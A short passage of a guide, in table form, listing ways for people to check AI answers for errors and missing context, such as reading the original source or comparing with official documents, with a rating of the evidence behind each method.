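| Read the source itself instead of an AI's explanation | Good: people with the full article caught far more errors than those with an explanation |

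To look for missing context:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before reading the answer, write down what it needs to cover | Partial: similar methods helped shoppers judge products and AI judges review medical notes |
| Compare the answer with a leaflet, an official guide or the original document | Partial: clinicians with the original record found about half of the omissions in AI summaries |
| Ask the model what else it needs to know about the situation | Untested |
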